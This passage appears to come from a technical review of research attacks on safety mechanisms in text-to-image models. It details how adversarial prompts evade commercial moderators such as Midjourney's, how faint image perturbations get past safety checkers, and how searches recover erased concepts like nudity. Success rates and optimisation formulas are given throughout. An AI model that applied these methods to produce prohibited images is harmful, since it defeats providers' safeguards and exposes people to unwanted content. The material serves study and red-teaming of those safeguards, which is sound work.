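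Their explanation for SLD is less convincing. They suggest that SLD steers away from a fixed list of sensitive words, which the adversarial prompts avoid. But SLD's correction depends on the noise predictions for a prompt, and therefore on the prompt's encoding, so a prompt that encodes like the original caption should trigger much the same correction, whatever words it contains. It seems more likely that SLD's medium setting, the second weakest of four, lets many such captions through anyway. Testing the unaltered captions on SLD would have settled the question, but Yang and colleagues report no such test.

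MMA-Diffusion's comparisons with other methods need some care. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 1,000 human-written sexual prompts from the I2P collection succeeded 61% of the time, but their task was easier because they did not have to reproduce any particular scene. For three versions of an older attack, which adds a few characters to a prompt, the paper lists averages of 21% to 29%, yet the separate scores from the three judges average 25% to 37%. The single-image figures for all four comparison methods on SDXL match those for the DALL·E 2 reimplementation to two decimal places, presumably because one set was copied by mistake. These problems do not affect MMA-Diffusion's own figures, which are consistent with the judges' separate scores, but they make the size of its lead uncertain.

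Removing the gibberish does little to stop the attack. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 delete special characters and anything that was not a dictionary word, 87% of the prompts still worked. The remaining words evidently convey most of the content.

### What the Midjourney figure counts

Yang and colleagues report headline success rates of 83.33% on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai, two commercial image services. Both services screened prompts with AI moderators whose workings the researchers did not know.

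These success rates are per description. The test used 30 human-written descriptions of unwanted images, divided among six themes. Yang and colleagues generated ten adversarial prompts for each description and submitted all of them. A description counted as a success if at least one of its ten prompts passed the moderator and produced an image that human raters accepted as a good match. The 83.33% therefore means that 25 of the 30 descriptions succeeded. With four images per prompt, each description had up to 40 chances to succeed.

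Yang and colleagues also report how often individual prompts worked, by theme. In the table below, "passed" is the share of prompts that the moderator let through. "Succeeded" is the share of all submitted prompts that passed and also produced the intended content in at least one of four images. The last row is an average weighted by the number of prompts in each theme.

| Theme | Prompts | Midjourney: passed | Midjourney: succeeded | Leonardo.Ai: passed | Leonardo.Ai: succeeded |
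|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 50 | 22% | 4% | 64% | 38% |
| Gore | 30 | 55% | 28% | 100% | 87% |
| Horror | 90 | 70% | 41% | 100% | 86% |
| Racism | 30 | 63% | 10% | 100% | 73% |
| Politics | 50 | 66% | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Well-known people | 50 | 100% | 49% | 100% | 58% |
| All | 300 | 64% | 32% | 94% | 72% |

A single adversarial prompt thus succeeded on Midjourney about 32% of the time. The rate was 3.96% for adult content, which was the subject of the 1,000-caption test. Eleven of the 50 adult-content prompts (22%) passed the moderator, and two of those eleven (18%) produced an adult image. The 50 prompts covered five descriptions, so adult content can account for at most two of the 25 successes. Nine of the 30 descriptions were horror, which Midjourney's moderator blocked much less often.

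Neither service blocked any of the prompts for well-known people, so filtering had little to do with those results. Most failures occurred because the attack had excluded the person's name. Without it, the prompts often produced someone associated with the target, such as Barack Obama instead of Joe Biden. When a prompt's meaning depends on one specific word, related words may not be enough to replace it.

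Yang and colleagues tested the services in the autumn of 2023, and both have changed since. Yan and colleagues later tested Leonardo.Ai, starting from the same 30 descriptions. They kept 245 adversarial prompts whose encodings were close to their targets', and 70.6% of these produced unsafe content in at least one of four images. That is close to the 72% in the table, but the two studies used different attacks, and Yan and colleagues used the MHSC classifier instead of human raters. The same prompts succeeded 53.9% of the time on the commercial service Runway and 37.6% on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. When at least two of the four images had to be unsafe, the rates were 53.5% for Leonardo.Ai, 36.3% for Runway and 24.9% for DALL·E 3.

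### Filters that assess meaning

Midjourney stopped 78% of the adult prompts even though the search had excluded the obvious words, so its moderator evidently did more than check prompts against a similar word list. Later benchmarks confirm that MMA-Diffusion's success depends heavily on the type of filter.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 14 kinds of risky content. With a keyword filter in place, the attack produced risky images for 64% of prompts on average, compared with 2% without the attack. With other safety filters, the attack's average ranged from 5% to 76%.

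Combining checks can be much more effective. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven image models with GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose language model, screening each prompt and a classifier inspecting each finished image. Only 4.25% to 5.25% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts got past both checks and produced harmful content. The rate was nearly the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as for much newer models such as FLUX.1-dev, so the safeguards mattered far more than the choice of image model. The language model probably provided most of the protection, since it detected nearly all of MMA-Diffusion's prompts on its own in a separate test.

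Even the best of the five attacks that Jin and colleagues tested succeeded for only about 8% of prompts, so MMA-Diffusion's low success rate was not due to a special weakness in that method. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transstratal Adversarial Attack*, likewise conclude that earlier attacks can defeat single layers of defence but are largely ineffective against several layers together. They also present an attack designed for layered systems, so the low success rates of earlier attacks may not hold for newer ones.

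### Getting past the safety checker

The image half of MMA-Diffusion attacks the check that runs after generation. This attack applies to image editing, in which a user uploads a picture, marks an area to repaint and describes what should appear there.

Suppose the safety checker blocked churches, and a user uploaded a photograph of a bare hill, marked the top and asked for a church. The user would get a black image, because the edited picture would be too similar to the checker's stored vector for churches. The attack changes the photograph too faintly for anyone to notice, using an optimiser to choose the change so that the edited picture still shows a church but scores below the checker's thresholds. This requires lowering several cosine similarities, whereas the text half of the attack raises one.

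To do this, the attacker needs to know how each small change to the uploaded photograph would affect the checker's scores, which requires computing the gradient from those scores back through the image model to the photograph. This is possible with Stable Diffusion because the image model, the checker's stored vectors and its thresholds are all public. Violence and gore require no attack, since Rando and colleagues found that the built-in checker does not screen for them.

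Yang and colleagues tested the image attack on about 60 pictures of synthetic people, using prompts for nudity. They first confirmed that, without the attack, the checker blocked the edited pictures. Human raters then judged whether the images that got past the checker contained the requested content.

With the attack, at least one of four edited images succeeded against the built-in checker in 88.52% of cases, and the rate with a single image was 78.69%. Yang and colleagues then tested the same altered pictures against two checkers not used in the optimisation. The four-image rate fell to 30.91% for MHSC and 20.00% for Q16. These figures follow the paper's table, as its text swaps the two names.

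The drop makes sense because the edited image still visibly contains the prohibited content. The faint changes only move it to the permitted side of one checker's boundary, and a checker trained differently has a different boundary. The text half of the attack transfers more easily because many image models use the same text encoder or a similar one.

When adversarial prompts replaced the ordinary ones, so that both halves of the attack were used together, the four-image rate against the built-in checker fell by only three points, to 85.48%. The prompt filter in this test was still a word list, so the result does not carry over to services with better filters. *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (2025) reuses the idea, adding a similar penalty for exceeding the checker's thresholds to an attack that changes the input picture but not the prompt.

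### Attacks that need less access

Later work has reduced the access needed to attack safety checkers. U3-Attack, by Yan and colleagues, uses gradients through the built-in checker and a public text encoder, but needs only pairs of inputs and outputs from the image model. The attack optimises a single visible patch that works on many pictures, rather than a faint change to each one.

They also repeated the MMA-Diffusion test on 61 pictures with the Stable Diffusion 1.5 editing model. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of four images succeeded.

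| Checker | MMA-Diffusion, original test | MMA-Diffusion, repeated by Yan and colleagues | U3-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in (used in the optimisation) | 88.5% | 83.6% | 98.4% |
| MHSC (unseen) | 30.9% | 23.0% | 54.1% |
| Q16 (unseen) | 20.0% | 16.4% | 36.1% |

The repeat puts MHSC and Q16 in the same order as the original table, which suggests the table is right and the text is wrong. U3-Attack transferred better to both unseen checkers, mainly because it optimised one patch over hundreds of pictures. When Yan and colleagues made a separate patch for each picture, success fell to 34.4% for MHSC and 18.0% for Q16, close to MMA-Diffusion's original results. A change fitted to one picture apparently depends more on the details of that picture and of the checker used in the optimisation.

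On Runway's commercial editing model, which had both a prompt filter and a safety checker, U3-Attack succeeded in 33% to 39% of cases, depending on which classifier judged the images, and MMA-Diffusion in roughly 8% to 12%. Yan and colleagues report that their text attack takes 2.7 minutes per prompt, compared with 30.6 minutes for MMA-Diffusion. The speed advantage may be smaller, since Yang and colleagues needed only about six minutes for MMA-Diffusion on the same type of graphics card.

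*Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes the attacker has no access to the weights of the image model or the checker. The attacker uses public CLIP encoders as surrogates and can send a limited number of queries to the target system. The attack applies to models that accept a picture as part of the prompt. It hides the attacker's aim, which can be a description or another image, in a faint change to a harmless picture.

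Shi and colleagues tested Mirage on three open models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Kandinsky 2.2), each with three different checkers. It succeeded in 51% to 96% of cases when the target was a description and in 18% to 98% when the target was an image. Successful attacks took one to nine queries on average. The lowest success rates for image targets, 18% and 28%, were against a checker that classifies the whole picture as safe or unsafe, used with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

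Attacks that used only the surrogates succeeded much less often than attacks that also queried the target system, especially for image targets. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, success with image targets and no queries was 7.5% against the built-in checker, 0.5% against the whole-picture classifier and 1.5% against NudeNet. Queries raised these rates to 79.5%, 18% and 43%. For descriptions, queries raised the success rates from between 34% and 58% to between 80% and 84%.

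Mirage's success rates are not comparable with MMA-Diffusion's because the two were measured differently. Shi and colleagues counted an image as a success if it passed the checker and its CLIP similarity to the attacker's aim was high enough. Yang and colleagues had people confirm that the prohibited content was present. Some of Mirage's successes may resemble the aim in setting, pose and style but lack the content a checker would block.

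Shi and colleagues also list MMA-Diffusion's image attack as unable to bypass safety checkers. Its success rates of 88.5% in the original test and 83.6% in the repeated test contradict this, at least for a checker whose weights the attacker has.

Mirage was tested only on open models, but altered pictures can also fool commercial systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) altered explicit pictures so that their embeddings matched those of dolls and teddy bears. Two commercial classifiers no longer flagged an altered picture as inappropriate. Three image-generating models redrew such pictures as cartoons with the explicit content intact.

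## Prompting4Debugging: matching the noise predictions of an unprotected model

Prompting4Debugging (P4D) runs the protected model alongside an unprotected one and searches for a prompt that makes both predict the same noise. This allows it to look for inputs that concept erasure failed to cover, which MMA-Diffusion's text search cannot do because it never uses the noise predictor.

Chin and colleagues call the method "debugging" because they intend it for developers who have added a safeguard and want to find the prompts that defeat it before releasing the model. For this purpose, any prompt that produces the prohibited image reveals a fault in the safeguard, even if no one would ever type it. Unlike MMA-Diffusion, P4D lets the search use words for the prohibited concept, and the resulting prompts often contain them. A word filter would catch many of these prompts, so P4D tests erased models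 and guidance safeguards but provides little information about prompt filters.

### From a French horn to an adversarial prompt

Suppose a developer has used ESD to remove French horns from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the prompt P, "a photo of a French horn", now produces something else. P4D first gives P to the original model, which generates a picture of a French horn. The encoder compresses this picture into a latent z, and P4D adds noise to z up to the level of some step t to get z_t.

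Both noise predictors then receive the same noisy latent. The unprotected one also receives P, and its prediction becomes the target. The protected one receives a candidate prompt P*, and the search adjusts P* to reduce the squared difference between the two predictions:

L = ‖ε_θ(z_t, W(P), t) − ε_θ′(z_t, P*, t)‖²

W is the text encoder, so W(P) is the c of earlier formulas. P* also passes through the encoder, although the formula omits this. Both sets of weights stay fixed. The gradient runs back through the protected noise predictor to the prompt, where the PEZ update described earlier uses it to change the tokens.

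Matching the noise should also match the picture, because a noise prediction implies a clean image. The program makes the noisy latent by the rule

z_t = √a · z + √(1 − a) · ε

where a shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. Solving for z with a predicted noise ε̂ gives the clean latent that the prediction implies:

ẑ = (z_t − √(1 − a) · ε̂) / √a

Two models that predict the same noise for the same z_t therefore imply the same clean latent. For example, if one element of the latent has z = 1 and ε = 0.5, and a = 0.64, then z_t = 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The predictions in this example are invented.

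| Model and prompt | Predicted noise | Implied clean value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, original prompt | 0.5 | 1.00 | (target) |
| Protected, original prompt | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Protected, optimised prompt | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

A low loss doesn't guarantee that an erased model will generate a French horn. For an erased model, the loss compares predictions without classifier-free guidance, but the sampler applies guidance, which multiplies the prompt's contribution. At a guidance scale of 7.5, an error of 0.1 in the conditional prediction becomes 0.75. The search also uses only noisy versions of the unprotected model's picture, whereas generation starts from pure noise and may pass through quite different latents. P4D therefore regularly generates images during the search to choose the best prompt.

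### Deriving the loss

Chin and colleagues justify their loss by intuition. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* derives a more general version from a statement about probabilities. Generation produces a sequence of latents, from pure noise z_T to the finished z_0. The attacker wants the protected model, given an adversarial condition c̃, to be about as likely to produce a particular sequence as the unprotected model is when given the original condition c:

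P_θ(z_0, …, z_T | c) ≈ P_θ′(z_0, …, z_T | c̃)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such distributions are. It is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, taken over sequences from the unprotected model. The attacker looks for the c̃ that minimizes it.

The probability of a sequence is a product of one factor per denoising step, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The starting noise has the same distribution in both models, so it cancels. At each remaining step, the model draws the next latent from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread. The divergence between two Gaussians with the same spread is proportional to the squared distance between their means. Each mean is a fixed combination of z_t and the predicted noise, and z_t is the same for both models, so only the difference between the noise predictions remains:

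L_white = Σ_t E ‖ρ [ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ′(z_t, c̃, t)]‖²

E is the average over latents that the unprotected model produces for c, and ρ is a weight. P4D's loss is one unweighted term of this sum, for a single sampled step t. If the search draws a new t at each update, the updates together approximate the unweighted sum.

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) had already used nearly the same derivation for erasure in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They train a model so that its prediction for "Grumpy Cat" matches the original model's prediction for "cat", whereas P4D keeps the weights fixed and changes the prompt. The derivation calls for latents from the middle of the original model's generation process, but both methods instead add noise to a finished picture, which takes much less computation.

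### A new prompt or an expanded one

P4D has two variants. P4D-N discards the original prompt and optimises N randomly initialised tokens, 16 by default. P4D-K keeps the original prompt, inserts a new token after every K tokens, and optimises only the inserted ones. K is 3 by default, so a nine-token prompt gains three new tokens. The resulting prompt is easier to read than one from P4D-N, and its length grows with that of the original.

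Chin and colleagues worried that a fixed length of 16 tokens might be too short for a complicated scene, so they also ran P4D-N with as many tokens as the original prompt. This usually lowered the success rate. Against SLD-STRONG, the second-strongest setting of SLD, it succeeded on 40% of nudity prompts, compared with 50% for 16 tokens. Their explanation is that a long prompt doesn't necessarily describe a complicated picture. The search has to reproduce the picture, and many words in user-written prompts may contribute little to it.

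### Test prompts and judges

Chin and colleagues tested ESD, two settings of SLD (SLD-MAX, the strongest, and SLD-STRONG) and a negative prompt. ESD and SLD used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the negative prompt used version 2.0. The researchers generated three images per prompt and kept a prompt only if the unprotected model produced the prohibited content and none of the protected model's three images contained it. The success rate without an attack is therefore zero.

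This selection left a different set of prompts for each safeguard. Of 854 nudity prompts from I2P, 361 qualified for ESD, 204 for SLD-MAX and 112 for SLD-STRONG. Success rates are therefore only roughly comparable between safeguards.

All 200 cases in the French horn test use the same sentence with different random seeds. The original collection had ten seeds, and Chin and colleagues added more. The test therefore measures how often P4D can recover a horn from many different target pictures, but not how well it works with other descriptions of horns. Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024) later reran the test on other objects and report success rates against ESD of 56% for churches and 48% for parachutes in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*.

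Chin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one of three images from the protected model contained the prohibited content. They used NudeNet to detect nudity, Q16 for the other I2P categories, a vehicle detector for cars, and a small ResNet classifier for French horns. They call the resulting figure the failure rate because it counts failures of the safeguard.

People then checked every image that a classifier had flagged. Random prompts often produced strange pictures that the classifiers mislabeled. Of the images flagged as French horns from prompts of random tokens, 96% were not horns. For P4D the share was 11% to 12%. The published success rates appear to be corrected for these errors. For example, reducing 70.5% (141 of 200 cases) by 11.18%, the share of flagged images that people rejected, gives P4D-N's published rate of 62.62% on French horns.

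The correction also matters for a separate test of P4D-N against ESD, which compared fixed lengths of 8, 16 and 32 tokens. Success seemed to dip at 16 tokens, but only that figure seems to include the correction. Without it, the success rate at 16 tokens rises from 51% to 54%, close to the 55% for 8 tokens, so the dip is probably not real.

### Results

The table compares P4D with two simple controls. One shuffles the words of the original prompt, and the other inserts random tokens where P4D-K inserts optimised ones. The last column counts a prompt as a success if either P4D variant succeeded on it.

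| Test | Prompts | Shuffled | Random insertions | P4D-N | P4D-K | Either variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 361 | 11.36% | 14.13% | 50.65% | 47.19% | 66.58% |
| SLD-MAX, nudity | 204 | 27.74% | 22.94% | 25.67% | 38.69% | 52.66% |
| SLD-STRONG, nudity | 112 | 21.96% | 23.12% | 34.03% | 37.84% | 55.29% |
| Negative prompt, nudity | 209 | 11.44% | 18.24% | 25.44% | 20.36% | 40.98% |
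| SLD-MAX, all of I2P | 1,667 | 21.96% | 18.93% | 22.05% | 25.54% | 40.93% |
| ESD, cars | 91 | 22.47% | 22.71% | 40.42% | 34.87% | 56.64% |
| ESD, French horns | 200 | 14.65% | 18.85% | 62.62% | 29.50% | 72.74% |

Chin and colleagues conclude that about half of the prompts a safeguard seems to handle can be altered to defeat it. This holds for the combined figures, where the attack gets two searches per prompt and each control gets one attempt. The gap between the single and combined columns also shows that the two variants often succeed on different prompts, so a developer who runs only one will miss many faults.

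ESD had blocked more of the ordinary nudity prompts than either SLD setting, yet P4D defeated it most often. Chin and colleagues suggest that ESD may only have broken the link between certain words and the content. The French horn result fits this explanation, because the edited model can still generate a horn, and a search that uses its gradients can usually find other tokens that produce one.

The results against SLD-MAX are much less impressive. Shuffling the prompt's words worked slightly more often than P4D-N on nudity prompts and just as often on I2P as a whole, so P4D-N gained nothing from using gradients there, at least while the safeguard was active during the search.

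Three further baselines help show what the unprotected model contributes. The first used the protected model's noise predictor, but its target was the noise actually added to the picture rather than the unprotected model's prediction. It succeeded on 26.59% of nudity prompts against ESD, about half of P4D-N's rate, so the unprotected model's prediction seems to be a better target than the true noise. The other two baselines did not use the protected model during optimization. The original PEZ method, which matches a picture according to CLIP, succeeded on 12.47% of prompts against ESD, and textual inversion, which learns a new embedding from a few pictures, succeeded on 11.91%.

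PEZ did better against all three guidance safeguards than against ESD, and its 24.51% on SLD-MAX almost matched P4D-N. Textual inversion did much better only on SLD-STRONG, where its 35.71% was slightly above P4D-N. It reached 13.73% on SLD-MAX and 8.13% against the negative prompt. P4D's clearest advantage is therefore against ESD, the only safeguard tested that changes the weights.

The successes did not depend much on the random seed. When Chin and colleagues tried ten new seeds for each successful P4D-N prompt, an average of 7.4 produced the prohibited content on ESD and 9.6 on SLD-MAX.

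### Switching the safeguard off during the search

A guidance safeguard corrects the noise prediction at every step, and in the tests above P4D computed its loss after this correction. Chin and colleagues then switched the safeguard off during the search and on again for the final test. P4D-N's success rate on SLD-MAX rose from 25.67% to 40.98%.

| Safeguard | P4D-N, safeguard on during search | P4D-N, off during search | P4D-K, on during search | P4D-K, off during search |
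|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-MAX | 25.67% | 40.98% | 38.69% | 39.11% |
| SLD-STRONG | 34.03% | 50.25% | 37.84% | 42.79% |
| Negative prompt | 25.44% | 27.93% | 20.36% | 32.46% |

Prompting4Debugging calls this effect "information obfuscation". When the safeguard is active, it makes the search less effective without making the model correspondingly safer. A developer who ran only the first version of the test would overestimate how well SLD-MAX works.

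SLD doesn't change the model's weights, so with SLD switched off for the search, the "protected" noise predictor and the unprotected one are the same network. The search is then for a second prompt that has the same effect on this network as the original. The original prompt would bring the loss to zero, but SLD is known to block it. The gradient contains no information about the safeguard, yet many of the prompts found this way get past it. An attacker could compute that gradient on a public copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without knowing how the safeguard works.

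Chin and colleagues compare the effect to a known problem with image classifiers. A classifier can mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to see, and gradients are the usual way to find such changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that many defences seemed to work only because they made the gradients useless. Some contained operations that have no gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Seven of nine defences presented at one conference relied on useless gradients, and adapted attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially.

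Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, and two of them resemble P4D's results on SLD-MAX. One is that an attack without access to the defence's gradients does better than one that uses them. The other is that random changes succeed where a gradient search fails.

The comparison is loose, however. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that cleans up a picture before classifying it. They still ran the cleaning step and ignored it only when computing the gradient. When they left such a step out of both the run and the gradient, the attack worked much less well or not at all, whereas P4D works better when it leaves SLD out of both. Chin and colleagues did not examine the gradients, but they hypothesise that the safeguard restricts which prompts the search can reach. It may also be harder to find a prompt that both reproduces the scene and cancels SLD's correction.

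Even for classifiers, the warning signs of gradient obfuscation are not conclusive, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The effect in P4D is also uneven, since P4D-K gained almost nothing on SLD-MAX. Whatever the cause, developers can run the search both with and without a guidance safeguard at little extra trouble, because the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that such safeguards are easy to remove from an open model.

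In a small repair experiment, Chin and colleagues added the adversarial prompts they had already found for each test case to its negative prompt, then ran P4D again. With the safeguard on during the search, P4D-K's success rate fell by half, from 20.36% to 10.05%. With it off, the rate fell only from 32.46% to 23.44%, so the weaker test, with the safeguard on, made the repair look more effective than it was. Even 23.44% may be optimistic, because each case's negative prompt contained the prompts that had already worked against it, and a developer cannot know in advance which attack a user will try.

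### Transfer between safeguards and to other models

Prompts found by attacking one safeguard often defeated others, but this transfer was much more common in one direction than in the other. The table gives the results for P4D-N on nudity prompts. From this point on, Chin and colleagues kept the guidance safeguards off during the search.

| Prompts found on | Tested on ESD | Tested on SLD-MAX | Tested on SLD-STRONG | Tested on negative prompt | No safeguard |
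|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 94.90% | 96.94% | 62.24% | 81.12% |
| SLD-MAX | 17.78% | 100% | 83.33% | 31.11% | 55.56% |
| SLD-STRONG | 19.30% | 71.93% | 100% | 17.54% | 47.37% |
| Negative prompt | 41.27% | 71.43% | 71.43% | 100% | 90.48% |

Prompts found on ESD defeated SLD-MAX 94.90% of the time, while prompts found on SLD-MAX defeated ESD only 17.78% of the time. P4D-K shows the same asymmetry, with rates of 91.06% and 32.56%. This is likely because a search on ESD has to find tokens that still work after the weights have changed. A search on SLD with the safeguard off uses the original weights, so it doesn't favour prompts that would still work after the weights are edited.

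In the last column, only 55.56% of the prompts that defeated SLD-MAX produced nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no safeguard, which is harder to explain. Chance is unlikely to be the cause, because these prompts worked so consistently on SLD-MAX with new seeds. For some unusual prompts, SLD's correction may push the image towards nudity instead of away from it, but Chin and colleagues don't investigate this.

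They then pooled all the successful prompts and tested each on all four safeguards. 37.28% of the 405 P4D-N prompts and 31.93% of the 384 P4D-K prompts defeated all four. They published these "universal" prompts as an additional test set for developers.

Prompting4Debugging also reports early 2024 tests of P4D-K's universal prompts on three models not used in the search. The prompts produced nudity 56.14% of the time on SDXL, 30.70% on Midjourney and 8.77% on DALL-E 3. The percentages imply about 114 prompts, so the DALL-E 3 figure corresponds to ten successes. DALL-E 3 refused some of the prompts, and most of the images it did produce contained no nudity. Commercial services change their models and moderation often, so the Midjourney and DALL-E 3 figures may no longer hold.

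In their follow-up paper, Chin and colleagues repeated the test with 272 P4D prompts. The rates on the commercial services were similar to those in the earlier test, at 22.43% for Midjourney and 10.67% for DALL-E 3. The rates on open models were far higher, at 94.49% for SDXL, 87.87% for FLUX and 87.13% for Stable Diffusion 3. They attribute the gap to moderation, which catches unnatural prompts more easily. The open-model rates show that other networks still interpret the prompts as descriptions of the content, but they are weak evidence of whether the prompts can defeat a safeguard.

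### The need for an unprotected twin

P4D's main requirement is a second model that is as similar as possible to the protected one but lacks the safeguard. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* points out that the two architectures must resemble each other, because otherwise the difference between their noise predictions has no clear meaning. It also notes that estimating the loss reliably may take many samples.

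A developer who has just erased French horns from a model can use the version saved before the edit as the unprotected model. Outsiders can do the same with an erased copy of an open model, because the original is public. A model trained from the start on filtered data has no such earlier version, so the closest substitute is a related model. The negative-prompt test may show the drawback of using one. It paired a protected Stable Diffusion 2.0 with an unprotected version 1.4, which has a different text encoder. This mismatch may have contributed to the low success rates, although the safeguard also differed.

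The search takes a fair amount of computation because it runs two models. Each prompt took 20 to 30 minutes on two graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Chin and colleagues compared the method with Advprompt, a black-box method that needed three to five hours per prompt. Each method had ten runs per test. P4D-N defeated ESD's nudity erasure in nine runs, while Advprompt did so in one. On French horns, P4D-N succeeded four times and Advprompt three. Those counts were reversed against the negative prompt, so the white-box method did not always do better, even in this small test.

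The method can be applied to newer architectures if an unprotected twin exists. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, ran P4D on erased copies of Flux.1 [dev], which replaces the U-Net with a transformer and predicts velocities instead of noise. Its T5 text encoder produces much larger encodings than CLIP, and optimizing a single prompt took more than 20 minutes. Depending on the erasure method, the classifier ranked Picasso's style first for 8% to 58% of prompts after the attack, compared with none before. For Van Gogh's style, the range after the attack was 4% to 18%.

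## UnlearnDiffAtk and its successors: attacking with the erased model alone

Prompting4Debugging needs an unprotected copy of the model because it uses that copy's noise predictions as its target. Zhang and colleagues' UnlearnDiffAtk, which raised the success rate on the erased concept of churches from 14% to 60%, needs only the erased model and a picture of the erased content. It relies on a diffusion model's ability to classify pictures as well as generate them.

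### A noise predictor as a classifier

Suppose someone adds noise to a photograph of a church and runs Stable Diffusion's noise predictor on the result, once with the prompt "church" and once with "French horn". The prediction will usually be more accurate with "church", because that word describes the image under the noise. The prompt with the lowest average error over many noise levels is the best label for the picture. In 2023 Alexander Li and colleagues showed that this method, called a diffusion classifier, can recognise objects without further training.

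For a picture x, let err(c) be the average error under prompt c:

err(c) = E ‖ε − ε_θ′(z_t, c, t)‖²

As before, θ′ stands for the erased model's weights, and the average runs over steps and noise samples. Bayes' rule converts the errors into probabilities. If all the labels c_1, c_2, … are equally likely beforehand, then

P(c_i | x) = P(x | c_i) / Σ_j P(x | c_j)

A diffusion model does not compute P(x | c) directly, but its training loss comes from an approximation to the logarithm of that probability. The classifier therefore treats P(x | c) as proportional to exp(−err(c)), which gives

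P(c_i | x) = 1 / Σ_j exp(err(c_i) − err(c_j))

Only differences between errors matter here. A cluttered picture may have a high error under every prompt and still get a clear label.

### From classifier to attack

The attacker takes a picture x that shows a church and looks for a prompt c′ that the erased model, used as a classifier, would accept as its label. Maximising P(c′ | x) means minimising the sum

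Σ_j exp(err(c′) − err(c_j))

As it stands, this requires a list of alternative labels and an error for each one. Zhang and colleagues remove them with a convexity bound. The difference a − b is the average of 2a and −2b, and the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality), so

exp(err(c′) − err(c_j)) ≤ ½ exp(2 err(c′)) + ½ exp(−2 err(c_j))

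The second term doesn't depend on c′, so the search can ignore it. The first term rises and falls with err(c′). The objective that remains is

minimise over c′: E ‖ε − ε_θ′(z_t, c′, t)‖²

This is the ordinary training loss, with the prompt changing instead of the weights.

A made-up example shows what is lost by using the bound. It compares two candidate prompts with the fixed labels "parachute" (error 0.6) and "French horn" (error 0.7).

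| Candidate | Error | Probability as a label | Exact term against "parachute" | Bound on that term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 37% | 0.90 | 1.51 |
| Second | 0.3 | 41% | 0.74 | 1.06 |

The bound is well above the exact value, so it is a poor guide to how probable a label is. An attacker who sees only an error of 0.3 can't tell whether the classifier would rate that prompt as more probable than "parachute". But the bound still ranks the candidates correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove this for two labels, and it holds for any fixed list because exp(err(c′) − err(c_j)) is the product of exp(err(c′)) and a factor that doesn't involve c′.

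A more practical weakness is that the objective does not single out the church. If the picture shows a church in the snow, a prompt can lower the error by describing the snow. The attack therefore needs a separate image classifier to check whether the model is generating churches again.

### Set-up and target pictures

UnlearnDiffAtk adds a few optimised tokens to the front of the original prompt. It uses three for objects and artistic styles, and five for the I2P prompts, which are longer. For each added position, it adjusts a set of weights over the whole vocabulary by gradient descent and converts them to a single real token. P4D instead adjusts one vector per position and rounds it to the nearest token.

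Against ESD's nudity erasure, the attack succeeded 76% of the time with its tokens in front of the prompt, 68% with them in the middle and 67% with them at the end. The front position may work better because CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so a token there can alter the encoding of every later word.

In the main tests the target pictures came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the attack still relied on the unprotected model, though only before the search began. To check whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues took the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead. Success on churches stayed at 60%, and on nudity it fell only from 76.05% to 73.94%. The attack evidently needs a suitable picture, but not one from the pre-edit version of the erased model, so it can be used when that version is unavailable.

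### Results against P4D

All the models in this comparison are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang and colleagues also ran P4D with tokens added before the original prompt, so that the two attacks had the same prompt format.

| Safeguard and content | Prompts | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 142 | 20.42% | 69.71% | 76.05% |
| ESD, violence | 756 | 27.12% | 80.56% | 80.82% |
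| ESD, illegal activity | 727 | 30.99% | 85.83% | 85.01% |
| ESD, Van Gogh's style | 50 | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| ESD, churches | 50 | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| ESD, parachutes | 50 | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| ESD, tench (a fish) | 50 | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| ESD, garbage trucks | 50 | 2% | 20% | 24% |
| SLD-MAX, nudity | 142 | 33.10% | 77.46% | 82.39% |
| Forget-Me-Not, churches | 50 | 52% | 98% | 96% |
| UCE, Van Gogh's style | 50 | 62% | 98% | 94% |

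The differences between the attacks are mostly small. The four-point lead on churches amounts to two prompts, and the six-point lead on nudity amounts to nine. But UnlearnDiffAtk came out ahead on all four objects erased with ESD, with 87 successes in 200 against 76 for P4D.

The lead on nudity also depends on the number of added tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried every length from three to nine, and the gap ranged from zero at seven tokens to eight points at eight tokens. It averaged about three points, half the main reported gap, which was for five tokens. When the tokens were added at the end of the prompt, the two attacks scored almost the same (66.90% and 66.20%).

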